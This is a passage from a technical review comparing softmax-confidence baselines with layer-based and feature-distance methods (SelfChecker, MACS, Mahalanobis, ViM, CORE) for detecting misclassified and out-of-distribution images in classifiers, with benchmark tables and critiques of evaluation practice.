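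The two percentages allow a partial comparison. The VGG-16 in the results made 783 errors, and if it is the same network, an MSP threshold of 0.8 would flag about 290 of them. Even with no false alarms, the F1 would be 54%, below SelfChecker's 60.5% on that network. But the 0.8 threshold is arbitrary. A threshold of 0.95 would flag more errors and more correct predictions, so its F1 could be higher or lower.

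Xiao and colleagues chose ConfidNet's threshold by its F1 on the validation set, but they don't report results for an MSP threshold chosen the same way, which would be the obvious test. They also left out temperature scaling. Separating errors from correct predictions depends on how confidence compares between images, which temperature can change, but they argue that scaling can't help because it doesn't change the order of the classes.

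The claim that softmax is unreliable has spread through citations. For example, *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) repeats it and cites earlier papers, including the one that introduced ConfidNet. The study's comparison includes SelfChecker and a newer tool called DeepInfer.

Results from a similar network give a rough idea of how the baseline might have performed. Gogulapati's ResNet-18 was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, and rejecting the 1,000 predictions with the lowest MSP flagged 60% of the errors and 6.2% of the correct predictions. Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-20 was 92.1% accurate, and SelfChecker flagged 52% of its errors and only 0.6% of its correct predictions. About 87% of the predictions SelfChecker flagged were therefore wrong, compared with 43% of those flagged by the MSP. This comparison favours SelfChecker, although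 a stricter MSP threshold would have narrowed the gap, since the predictions with the lowest MSP are the most likely to be wrong.

On CIFAR-100, Xiao and colleagues' system flagged 2,468 wrong predictions and 493 right ones, so 83% of its alarms were correct. If the alarms are really that precise, they should also make it easy to improve the classifier. Replacing every flagged prediction with the class that had the second-highest softmax probability would lose the 493 right answers, but it would raise overall accuracy if the second class was right for more than 20% of the 2,468 errors. Xiao and colleagues didn't report this test, which needs no new training and would be a useful check on their results.

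### The 2022 extension

The extended version, SelfChecker++, keeps the alarm but finds alternative predictions differently. It trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images like those in the training set. When an image raises an alarm, SelfChecker++ searches for the closest image that the GAN can generate and gives that to the classifier instead. This is meant to remove noise or deliberate changes while keeping the object recognisable.

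The alarm figures look worse than the earlier ones, although the method is the same. Xiao and colleagues report alarms on 63.10% of wrong predictions and 5.77% of right ones. The increase in false alarms comes almost entirely from one additional classifier, a ConvNet that is only 44% accurate on CIFAR-100. SelfChecker++ flagged 48% of the ConvNet's right predictions.

SelfChecker++ had an F1 score of 80% on that classifier, one of its best results, even though it rejected almost half of the correct predictions. Rejecting every prediction would have scored 72%. F1 doesn't count the correct predictions that a check accepts, so when most predictions are wrong, a check can score well by rejecting nearly everything. This makes an average F1 over classifiers with very different error rates hard to interpret.

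Xiao and colleagues also tested the extension, SelfChecker++, on adversarial examples generated by four attack methods for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. It detected 70% of them on average. Its F1 score was 80%, compared with 46% for Dissector. On test sets that mixed ordinary and adversarial images, accuracy was 49% for the original classifiers, 51% with SelfChecker's alternative predictions and 70% with those from the GAN.

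The GAN worked best in combination with the alarm. When Xiao and colleagues used it on every image, accuracy rose by less on the mixed MNIST and Fashion MNIST sets. On the mixed CIFAR-10 sets, accuracy fell from between 45% and 54% for the original network to between 25% and 29%. The method is also slow, taking 259 ms to check an image and generate a replacement for a ResNet-20. The extension again compares SelfChecker with SelfOracle, Dissector and ConfidNet, but not with a softmax baseline.

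### A multi-layer score that includes the baseline

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) did run the comparison for a different layer-based check, which they introduce in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring (MACS) replaces SelfChecker's single inferred class per layer with a set of class probabilities.

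For each chosen layer, MACS compresses the features into a shorter vector and groups the training images into clusters. It records the share of each class in each cluster. It then uses a new image's position among the clusters to calculate a probability for every class at that layer. If an image belongs 70% to a cluster that is half cats and 30% to one that is all dogs, the probability of "cat" at that layer is 0.35.

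MACS puts the probabilities from all the chosen layers into a table and compares it with a typical table for the predicted class, built from training images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, an early layer may regularly mistake cats for dogs. When the network predicts "cat", SelfChecker would count a "dog" at that layer as disagreement unless its search had excluded the layer, but MACS treats it as normal for a cat.

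Capelli and colleagues tested a VGG16 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which they had adapted to CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC for separating inputs that the system should accept from several kinds that it should reject:

| Inputs to reject | VGG16: MACS | VGG16: MSP | ViT-B/16: MACS | ViT-B/16: MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified CIFAR-100 images | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
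| Photographs of places (Places365) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial, BIM attack | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Adversarial, PGD attack | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial, Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial, DeepFool attack | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

For ordinary errors, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranked predictions better on both networks. DOCTOR, which also needs only the softmax output, performed equally well. Two versions of a check based on distances in feature space had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.72, so access to internal features does not guarantee a better score.

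MACS did slightly better than the MSP when the threshold for each check was set to accept 95% of the correct predictions. MACS then accepted 63% of the VGG16's errors and the MSP accepted 65%, a difference of about 46 of the 2,300 errors in the test set. For the transformer, the figures were 55% and 57%. Capelli and colleagues consider this result more important in practice than the AUROC, because accepting an error usually does more harm than rejecting a correct prediction. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them.

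MACS had a clear advantage on the BIM and PGD attacks. These attacks push the network towards a wrong class until it is highly confident, so the MSP provides almost no information. But the internal layers' features still didn't match the typical pattern for that class. With the settings in this test, the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks only barely changed the prediction, so the MSP was low and detected them well.

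MACS also seemed better at detecting corrupted images. At the 95% threshold and the strongest level of corruption, it accepted 54% of the VGG16's images, while the MSP accepted 68%. But in this test, accepting any corrupted image counts as an error, even if the network still classified it correctly, so the result doesn't show that MACS would let through fewer wrong predictions.

However, MACS added 2.8 times the network's own running time on the VGG16 and 0.95 times on the transformer.

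MACS flagged 37% of the errors that Capelli and colleagues' VGG16 made on CIFAR-100, and the MSP flagged 35%, each while rejecting 5% of right predictions. SelfChecker flagged 84% of the errors that Xiao and colleagues' VGG-16 made on the same dataset, while rejecting 6.6% of right predictions. The small difference in false alarms can't explain such a large gap. SelfChecker may be far better than both scores, or its network's errors may have been easier to detect. Xiao and colleagues' network was only 67% accurate, compared with 77% for Capelli and colleagues' network. Running the MSP on it would help to distinguish these explanations.

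### Tracking changes from layer to layer

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) treats the features at successive layers as a signal that changes as it passes through the network. The method summarises the features at five points in a ResNet-50. It uses Fourier and wavelet transforms to measure how quickly the values vary across the image, and statistics such as the mean and variance to describe their distribution. A small recurrent network then processes the five summaries in order and estimates the probability that the classifier's prediction is wrong.

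The hypothesis is that features change more abruptly between layers when the network makes a mistake. On CIFAR-10, the average change, which Arunan calls spectral drift, was 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for right ones. The difference is statistically significant but very small compared with the spread of about 1 within each group. On its own, spectral drift would have an AUROC of only about 0.55.

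The complete method reached an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.505 for the MSP. Its three training runs scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one did no better than chance. Removing the Fourier features from the 0.909 run raised its AUROC to 0.958, although Arunan cautions that the two versions trained for different lengths of time. Even so, the method's performance may not come from the spectral features. An early trial with a smaller ResNet-18 reached only 0.519.

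The MSP's low score of 0.505 is a bigger problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 with a network of similar accuracy, which suggests a fault in the evaluation. Energy, ODIN and an ensemble of three networks also scored between 0.50 and 0.56. Arunan attributes these results to the difficulty of detecting natural errors, but the MSP has done this well on CIFAR-10 since 2016. The paper also describes training and testing the detector on errors from the validation set, without explaining how the two groups were kept separate. If they overlapped, the detector could have memorised some of the test cases, an advantage the MSP didn't have.

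## Checking how far an input lies from the training data in feature space

SelfChecker finds the class that a layer's features most resemble but discards how strong the resemblance is. A distance check keeps that information. It measures how far an input's features, usually from the penultimate layer, lie from those of the training data, and rejects the input if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold can be set without examples of failures, and a common choice is the distance within which 95% of familiar inputs fall.

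### A strange input and an ambiguous one

Suppose a network has two penultimate features and two equally common classes. The features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction, centred at (2, 0) for one class and (−2, 0) for the other. The ideal logit gap between the classes is then 4 times the first feature and doesn't depend on the second.

An input at (2, 9) has a logit gap of 8 and an MSP of 0.9997, the same values as an input at the class centre. But it lies 9 units from that centre, and 95% of the class lies within 2.45 units of it, so a distance check easily rejects the input.

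An input at (0.2, 0) has a logit gap of 0.8 and a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.69, and its prediction has a 31% chance of being wrong. But the input lies only 1.8 units from the nearer centre, and 20% of that class lies further out. A distance threshold strict enough to reject it would therefore also reject a fifth of all familiar inputs.

A system shouldn't necessarily reject (2, 9). If the image shows an object from a third class, the prediction is certainly wrong. If it shows a familiar object through a new camera that raises the second feature, the prediction is almost certainly right. The distance is 9 in both cases because it measures how unusual the input is, not how likely the network is to be wrong.

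### Mahalanobis distance

Real features have different spreads and tend to vary together. If the second feature had a standard deviation of 10 in the training data, a value of 9 would be unremarkable. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring distance along each direction in units of the training data's spread in that direction.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the mean features $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. For $N$ training images with features $h_i$ and labels $y_i$,

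$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i-\mu_{y_i})(h_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top, \qquad D_k(h) = (h-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$$

The confidence score is the negative of the smallest $D_k$. $D_k$ is a squared distance, so the example inputs have values of 81 and 3.24. A user has to store one mean per class and the inverse covariance matrix.

The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by pointing out that such classes produce exactly the probabilities that a softmax layer computes, as in the example above. But other feature distributions can produce the same probabilities, so a good softmax layer doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also show that assigning each image to the class with the smallest $D_k$ is about as accurate as the softmax prediction. This is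 evidence that the class centres are well placed, but the check depends on how the data are distributed far from the centres.

Their results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD inputs, separate the distance itself from two additions:

| Score | AUROC | OOD images rejected when 95% of familiar ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.899 | 32% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 87% |
| Distance, penultimate features | 0.939 | 55% |
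| Distance, with altered image | 0.983 | 92% |
| Distance, several layers | 0.984 | 91% |
| Distance, both additions | 0.991 | 96% |

More than half of the gain over the MSP came from two additions to the basic distance score. One alters the image slightly, as ODIN does, but in the direction that reduces the distance. The other computes the distance at several layers and sums the results, using weights fitted by logistic regression. Capelli and colleagues object that fitting these weights requires OOD or adversarial examples. Lee and colleagues report that they could choose the settings using only training images without losing performance.

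### The trouble with many dimensions

A covariance matrix estimated from too little data has no inverse. With 512 features and ten classes, an inverse requires at least 522 training images, and features that don't vary can prevent one even in larger training sets. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the inverse often doesn't exist and that a pseudo-inverse replaces it. The pseudo-inverse gives no weight to directions in which the training data never varied, so an input that is unusual only in those directions gets no penalty.

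Even a perfect covariance estimate leaves another problem. The distance is a sum over independent directions,

$$D_k(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\ell_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $\ell_j$ is how far the input lies from the class mean along direction $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training data in that direction. For a familiar input, every term averages about 1, whether or not the direction helps to recognise anything. With 2,048 Gaussian features, the sum averages 2,048 and has a standard deviation of 64. An input that is five standard deviations off in a single direction adds 25 to this sum, which is too little to notice.

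Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, observed this dilution in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD inputs. The two sets of images differed clearly along the 120 directions with the largest variance, but hardly at all along the others, which still made up much of the total. The AUROC was 0.75. Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance $D_0$ to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels:

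$$R_k(h) = D_k(h) - D_0(h)$$

A direction in which the classes don't differ adds about the same amount to both terms, so its contributions cancel out. The relative distance raised the AUROC to 0.81, but the MSP had already reached 0.80. On a benchmark of DNA sequences, the plain distance scored 0.53, the relative distance 0.69 and the MSP 0.67. As that network trained, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%.

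The relative distance helps less once a pretrained network has been fine-tuned, or trained further on the task at hand. With a fine-tuned vision transformer on the same CIFAR test, the plain distance scored 0.944, the relative distance 0.931 and the MSP 0.923. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish classes.

Cancelling these directions can make the check miss strange inputs, as the two-dimensional example shows. All the data together have a variance of 5 along the first feature and 1 along the second. For (2, 9), the relative distance is 81 − 81.8 = −0.8, the same as at the class centre. For (0.2, 0), it is 3.2. Like softmax, the relative distance therefore flags the ambiguous input (0.2, 0) but misses the strange input (2, 9).

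*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) corrects the covariance matrix by adjusting it dynamically rather than setting it in advance. With ResNet-18 networks and OOD images close to the training classes, this raised the average AUROC from 0.69 for the plain distance to 0.80.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

A nearest-neighbour check makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the penultimate features of the training images, each divided by its length, and measure the distance from a new input to the $k$-th closest one, $z_{(k)}$:

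$$s(h) = -\left\|\frac{h}{\|h\|} - z_{(k)}\right\|$$

The check uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour instead of the closest one, so a single stray training image can't make a strange input look familiar. It needs no class labels. However, dividing a feature vector by its length discards information. In the two-dimensional example, (2, 9) and (0.2, 0.9) become the same point, although they lie 9 and 2 units from the class centre. With hundreds of features, a vector's direction contains far more detail, so losing the length usually matters less.

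Nearest-neighbour distances can also mislead in high dimensions, because a few training points, known as hubs, can be among the nearest neighbours of many others. OOD inputs may then appear close to the training data too. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, blame hubs for poor results on a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) trained on ImageNet. The AUROC was 0.45 with 1% of the training images stored, 0.37 with 10%, and 0.78 with all of them. A value below 0.5 means that OOD images tended to lie closer to the stored images than familiar ones did. Having too few stored images can't be the whole cause, since the AUROC fell when the share stored rose from 1% to 10%. But Yang and colleagues didn't measure how common hubs were, so their explanation is unconfirmed.

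Trust Score, which *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) introduced, also uses distances to training examples, but it takes the network's prediction into account. It first removes a chosen fraction of each class's training points, those in the sparsest regions. It then divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class:

$$T(h) = \frac{\min_{k\neq\hat y} d(h, H_k)}{d(h, H_{\hat y})}$$

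Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and $d(h, H_k)$ is the distance to the remaining points of class $k$. A ratio below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one. The method assumes that the class with the closest dense group of examples is usually the right one.

The definition also allows distances to class centres, which are easy to calculate for the example. An ordinary input at (2, 1) has a Trust Score of 4.1, while (2, 9) has 1.1 and (0.2, 0) has 1.2. A threshold of 2 would reject both problem inputs, but the score doesn't distinguish between them, because the ratio approaches 1 both near the boundary between two classes and far from all the classes.

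### ViM

ViM, a method by Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), combines the logits with a distance of a different kind. Most of the variation in the training features lies in a limited number of directions, which span their main subspace. ViM measures the length of the part $r$ of a new feature vector that falls outside this subspace, where it can pick up some of the directions that are invisible to the logits. Its confidence score is

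$$\log\sum_k e^{z_k} - \alpha\,\|r\|$$

The log-sum-exp is the negative energy, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the length to match the size of the logits. The user stores the subspace and $\alpha$. The assumption is that familiar inputs stay close to the subspace and OOD inputs often don't.

In the example, the main direction is horizontal, so $\|r\|$ is 9 for (2, 9) and 0 for (0.2, 0). The logits are plus and minus twice the first feature, so the log-sum-exp is 4.0 for (2, 9) and 0.8 for (0.2, 0). Confidence is therefore reduced for the strange input, (2, 9), because of its large distance, and for the ambiguous input, (0.2, 0), because of its small log-sum-exp. The
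 value of $\alpha$ determines how much each reduction counts.

### Feature length and the training recipe

The same distance can work well on one network and badly on another with the same architecture. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 ready-made ImageNet classifiers and measured the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. Four of the networks were ViT-B/16 transformers pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k with different training recipes. With the plain Mahalanobis distance, their shares were 26%, 31%, 47% and 54%, and the network with the 54% share was the most accurate classifier of the four.

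Müller and Hein trace the problem to the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class is Gaussian in many dimensions, its vectors should have nearly equal lengths. In a SwinV2 transformer, the lengths varied much more than that, both within and between classes, and they were strongly related to the distance. Short vectors got small distances whether or not the image was familiar, and many OOD images had short vectors. The check could accept plain black or single-colour images, because they cause little activation in the network. In ten of 17 sets of simple artificial images, it accepted more than 10% of the images.

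To fix this, they divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. For the SwinV2 network, this made the class covariances more similar and the features more nearly Gaussian. The check then accepted no more than 10% of the images in any of the 17 artificial sets.

The table gives the share of OOD images that passed, averaged over all 44 networks. NINCO is an OOD dataset whose creators removed images showing ImageNet classes. Such images contaminate most of the other datasets.

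| Score | Five OOD datasets | NINCO alone |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% | 43.2% |

Normalising improved on the plain distance for 41 of the 44 networks. The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two transformers whose feature lengths already behaved as a Gaussian model predicts. On the transformers, the share of OOD images accepted rose by almost 3 percentage points. The gain was largest for another ResNet-50 that had learned its features with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. On that network, the share fell from 95.5%, no better than chance, to 44.5%.

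On these averages, Mahalanobis++ is a much safer default than the plain distance, but more than a third of OOD images still passed. The improvement was even smaller on smaller networks. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, 73% of OOD images passed with Mahalanobis++, compared with 81% with the MSP.

### CORE

Yang and colleagues argue that distance checks are unreliable because they mix two kinds of information: how strongly the features support the predicted class, and whether they look like those of a real member of that class. CORE separates the two. With $w$ as the final layer's weight vector for the predicted class, it splits the features into

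$$h_\parallel = \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad h_\perp = h - h_\parallel$$

For each class, CORE stores the average direction of $h_\perp$ over some training images. A new input's membership score is the cosine between its $h_\perp$ and the stored direction for the predicted class. CORE rescales this cosine and the negative energy to the same mean and spread on training data, then adds them. ViM uses only the length of $h_\perp$, so it can't detect when $h_\perp$ has a normal length but an unusual direction.

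The comparison covers five networks, each with eight OOD datasets, and 16 other scores. For the ImageNet networks, every method that needed training images got about 1% of them, or 13 per class. ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance. The values are average AUROCs:

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet | Average |
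|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 | 0.727 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
| ViM | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.896 | 0.816 |
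| ComboOOD | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.817 | 0.805 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.849 |

The plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances were worse than the MSP on average. CORE had the best average and no bad result, although its lead over Mahalanobis++ was only 0.013. Much of its strength comes from adding two scores, membership and energy, which averaged 0.813 and 0.806 on their own.

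The theory behind CORE is weaker than its results. Yang and colleagues describe $h_\perp$ as everything the classifier discards, but it is perpendicular only to the weights of the predicted class, so it can still change the logits of all the other classes and therefore the energy. A right angle between two vectors also does not make the scores statistically independent. On familiar images, the correlation between the scores was below 0.1 for three networks but 0.49 for the WideResNet.

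CORE also assumes that the leftover features of a class share a direction. This assumption fails in the two-dimensional example, where they point up as often as down and average to zero, leaving no direction to store. But Yang and colleagues found such a direction in all five of their networks, and it separated familiar from OOD images more clearly in the two transformers.

OOD images that closely resemble the training classes remain difficult to detect. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD inputs, CORE scored 0.774 and the MSP scored 0.787.

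### Strange inputs and wrong predictions

All these comparisons test OOD detection, not misclassification detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, removed the class labels from the Mahalanobis distance and measured only how far an input lay from the training data as a whole. This version detected OOD inputs almost as well as the original. They conclude that the distance does not depend on how confident the classification is, which makes it a useful complement to the MSP but a doubtful replacement.

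### Memory, time and access

Yang and colleagues timed several checks on one graphics processor, using a ResNet-50 with 2,048 penultimate features and 1,000 classes. The times include computing the score but not running the network on the image.

| Check | What it must read | Memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP or energy | Logits | None | Under 0.001 ms |
| CORE | Features, logits, final-layer weights, labelled training images | 8 MB | Under 0.001 ms |
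| ViM | Features, logits, training images | 8 MB | About 0.01 ms |
| Mahalanobis, plain or normalised | Features, labelled training images | 32 MB | About 0.01 ms |
| Nearest neighbour | Features, training images | 105 MB | 0.34 ms |

Even the slowest of these is far quicker than SelfChecker, which took 35 ms per input on its own test networks. But the nearest-neighbour figures are for 1% of the ImageNet training set. Storing the full set takes about 10 GB, and an exact search would need about a hundred times as many comparisons. Trust Score has similar demands because it also keeps most of the training examples. The relative Mahalanobis distance needs a second covariance matrix. Altering the image, as Lee and colleagues do, requires gradients and another pass through the network.

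Lack of access is often a bigger obstacle than speed. If an online service returns only class probabilities, the MSP is the only check in the table that a user can run. A downloaded network exposes its features, but the user still needs images of the classes it predicts. A small sample can be enough, since using all the ImageNet training images instead of 1% of them raised AUROC by at most 0.008 for CORE and 0.014 for Mahalanobis++.

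Retraining the network changes its features, so the user has to recompute everything stored for the check. Adding a class can take less computation. Lee and colleagues do it without retraining, by computing the mean features of the new class and updating the shared covariance matrix.

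## Which check detects which kind of failure

Softmax scores are usually better than feature-based checks at finding wrong predictions on familiar images. They keep most of that advantage when blur, noise or a new camera changes how the images look. Feature-based checks are better at finding images that have little in common with the training classes. When an unfamiliar object resembles a known class, which check works better depends on the dataset and the network.

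Benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 established this pattern. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the result for wrong predictions, and improved distance checks have strengthened the case for using internal features to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

### Wrong predictions on familiar inputs

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two families on six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), iWildCam (animal pictures from automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs in 13 broad groups) and CAMELYON (microscope images of tissue that may contain a tumour). For each dataset they trained a small convolutional network and adapted a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

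They applied the Mahalanobis distance to the transformer. They tested ConfidNet, which also uses features, on the convolutional network. The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000. Lower values are better, and only figures for the same network are comparable.

| Familiar test images | Transformer: MSP | Transformer: Mahalanobis | Convolutional: MSP | Convolutional: ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
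| iWildCam | 86.1 | 188 | 62.3 | 143 |
| BREEDS | 1.89 | 4.71 | 8.19 | 8.30 |
| CAMELYON | 0.09 | 1.23 | 10.1 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 5.62 | 5.32 |
| SVHN | 4.02 | 5.21 | 4.85 | 4.81 |

The MSP beat the Mahalanobis distance on all six datasets, and by a factor of two or more on three of them. ConfidNet's AURC was within about 5% of the MSP's on four datasets, half as large on CAMELYON and more than twice as large on iWildCam. The CAMELYON gain is less certain because results there varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten instead of the usual five.

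The MSP's lead depends on computing the softmax precisely enough. Pearce and colleagues found no harm from saturation in their networks, but Jaeger and colleagues found a great deal in the transformer, which is more accurate and more confident. On CIFAR-10, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic affected 82% of the test images. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the MSP's AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 and lowered its AURC (again multiplied by 1,000) from 3.48 to 0.95. The Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 1.48, so it would have beaten the MSP in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit. Comparing checks on a very confident network at the default precision can therefore make the wrong one look best. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling before the softmax.

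Results were similar on medical images, where no score consistently beat the MSP. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. Three of the scores, Trust Score, ConfidNet and DUQ, use features. DUQ trains the network to classify by distance to class centres. The other six scores use the softmax output, several passes through one network, or several networks.

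Trust Score did well on four datasets but was clearly worse than the MSP on kidney cells and chest X-rays. In Bernhardt and colleagues' two-dimensional maps of the features, the classes were less clearly separated in those two datasets. This fits how Trust Score works, since the distance to the nearest other class means little where classes overlap. DUQ's problem on breast ultrasound was low accuracy. Its best version classified only 56% of images correctly, compared with 74% for the ordinary network, so using it would have created many errors that the ordinary network didn't make.

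Bernhardt and colleagues chose the AUROC because the AURC also improves when the classifier is more accurate. Jaeger and colleagues prefer the AURC for the same reason. Both benchmarks favour the softmax baseline, so the result probably doesn't depend on the measure. Neither benchmark shows that the baseline is good enough for a hospital. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on all six medical datasets, but at a threshold that rejected 20% of correct predictions, it missed a large share of the errors on most of the datasets.

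The MSP also did better in newer studies. It ranked errors better than the multi-layer score that Capelli and colleagues proposed in 2025. Kalita and Singh tested a consistency score, which measures how stable a prediction is under six mild changes to the image, such as a small rotation or a little noise. Across 201 evaluations, it did worse than the MSP on average in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, although it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

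Kalita and Singh can explain the poor result. If $\gamma$ is the logit margin and $\Delta$ is the change in the logits when the image changes, the predicted class can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the margin between the top two is 2. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers the top logit by 1 and raises the runner-up by 1, a Euclidean distance of about 1.41. The stability of a prediction therefore depends on the margin, which can be calculated from the softmax output, and on how far the logits move. Among images with similar margins, the size of that movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515, so the extra passes through the network mostly measured the margin again.

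Their check doesn't read internal features, so the result doesn't rule out useful information in those features. None of these benchmarks include SelfChecker, which has the strongest reported results of any layer-based check. Jaeger and colleagues used only the plain Mahalanobis distance, not the normalised version that Müller and Hein proposed in 2025.

### Covariate shift

For covariate shift, Jaeger and colleagues tested the same networks on images from new camera locations and hospitals, on varieties of object missing from the training set, and on images with 15 kinds of corruption. The figures are again AURC values multiplied by 1,000.

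| Shifted test images | Transformer: MSP | Transformer: Mahalanobis | Convolutional: MSP | Convolutional: ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new locations | 70.6 | 170 | 69.5 | 144 |
| BREEDS, new varieties | 105 | 159 | 175 | 176 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 | 143 | 132 |
| CIFAR-100, new varieties | 70.0 | 158 | 230 | 232 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 | 289 | 290 |
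| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.77 | 16.0 | 93.0 | 88.8 |

The MSP again beat the Mahalanobis distance everywhere. One would expect this if the distance measures how unusual an image is, because many of these unusual images still get the right label. ConfidNet was again close to the MSP except on iWildCam.

A check that does better on familiar images can do worse after a shift. On the transformer, averaging the softmax over 50 passes with Monte Carlo dropout gave a slightly better AURC than the MSP on familiar CAMELYON images (0.05 against 0.09). On images from the new hospital, its AURC was 304, almost five times that of the MSP. Both scores come from the softmax output, so the choice of softmax score matters as well as the choice between softmax and internal features.

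Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, did not test any feature-based checks, but their results show how a softmax threshold behaves when images deteriorate. They chose each threshold on ordinary validation images so that it rejected about 10% of the right predictions. They then applied it to ordinary and corrupted test images:

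| Dataset | Overall error rate, ordinary | Overall error rate, corrupted | Accepted, ordinary | Accepted, corrupted | Error rate among accepted, ordinary | Error rate among accepted, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4% | 26% | 88% | 48% | 1% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18% | 18% | 80% | 81% | 10% | 11% |
| European traffic signs | 19% | 21% | 75% | 70% | 3% | 3% |
| ImageNet, average of eight networks | 26% | 50% | 79% | 54% | 16% | 25% |

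On MNIST and ImageNet, where corruption caused many more errors, the MSP threshold accepted far fewer images after corruption. On CIFAR-10, corruption barely affected accuracy, and the share of accepted images hardly changed. A distance check might have rejected many of these images for no benefit. But the MSP threshold did not hold the error rate steady. On ImageNet, a quarter of the accepted predictions were wrong after corruption, compared with 16% before.

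Weiss and Tonella also compared the MSP with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, using a measure that combines the accuracy of the accepted predictions with the share accepted. They ranked 11 scores in each test on the three datasets for which they trained their own networks. The best ensemble score, the share of networks that voted for the winning class, had an average rank of 3.9, compared with 5.1 for the MSP and between 5.8 and 6.4 for the dropout scores. No score ranked first in every test. The MSP needed only one network and one forward pass.

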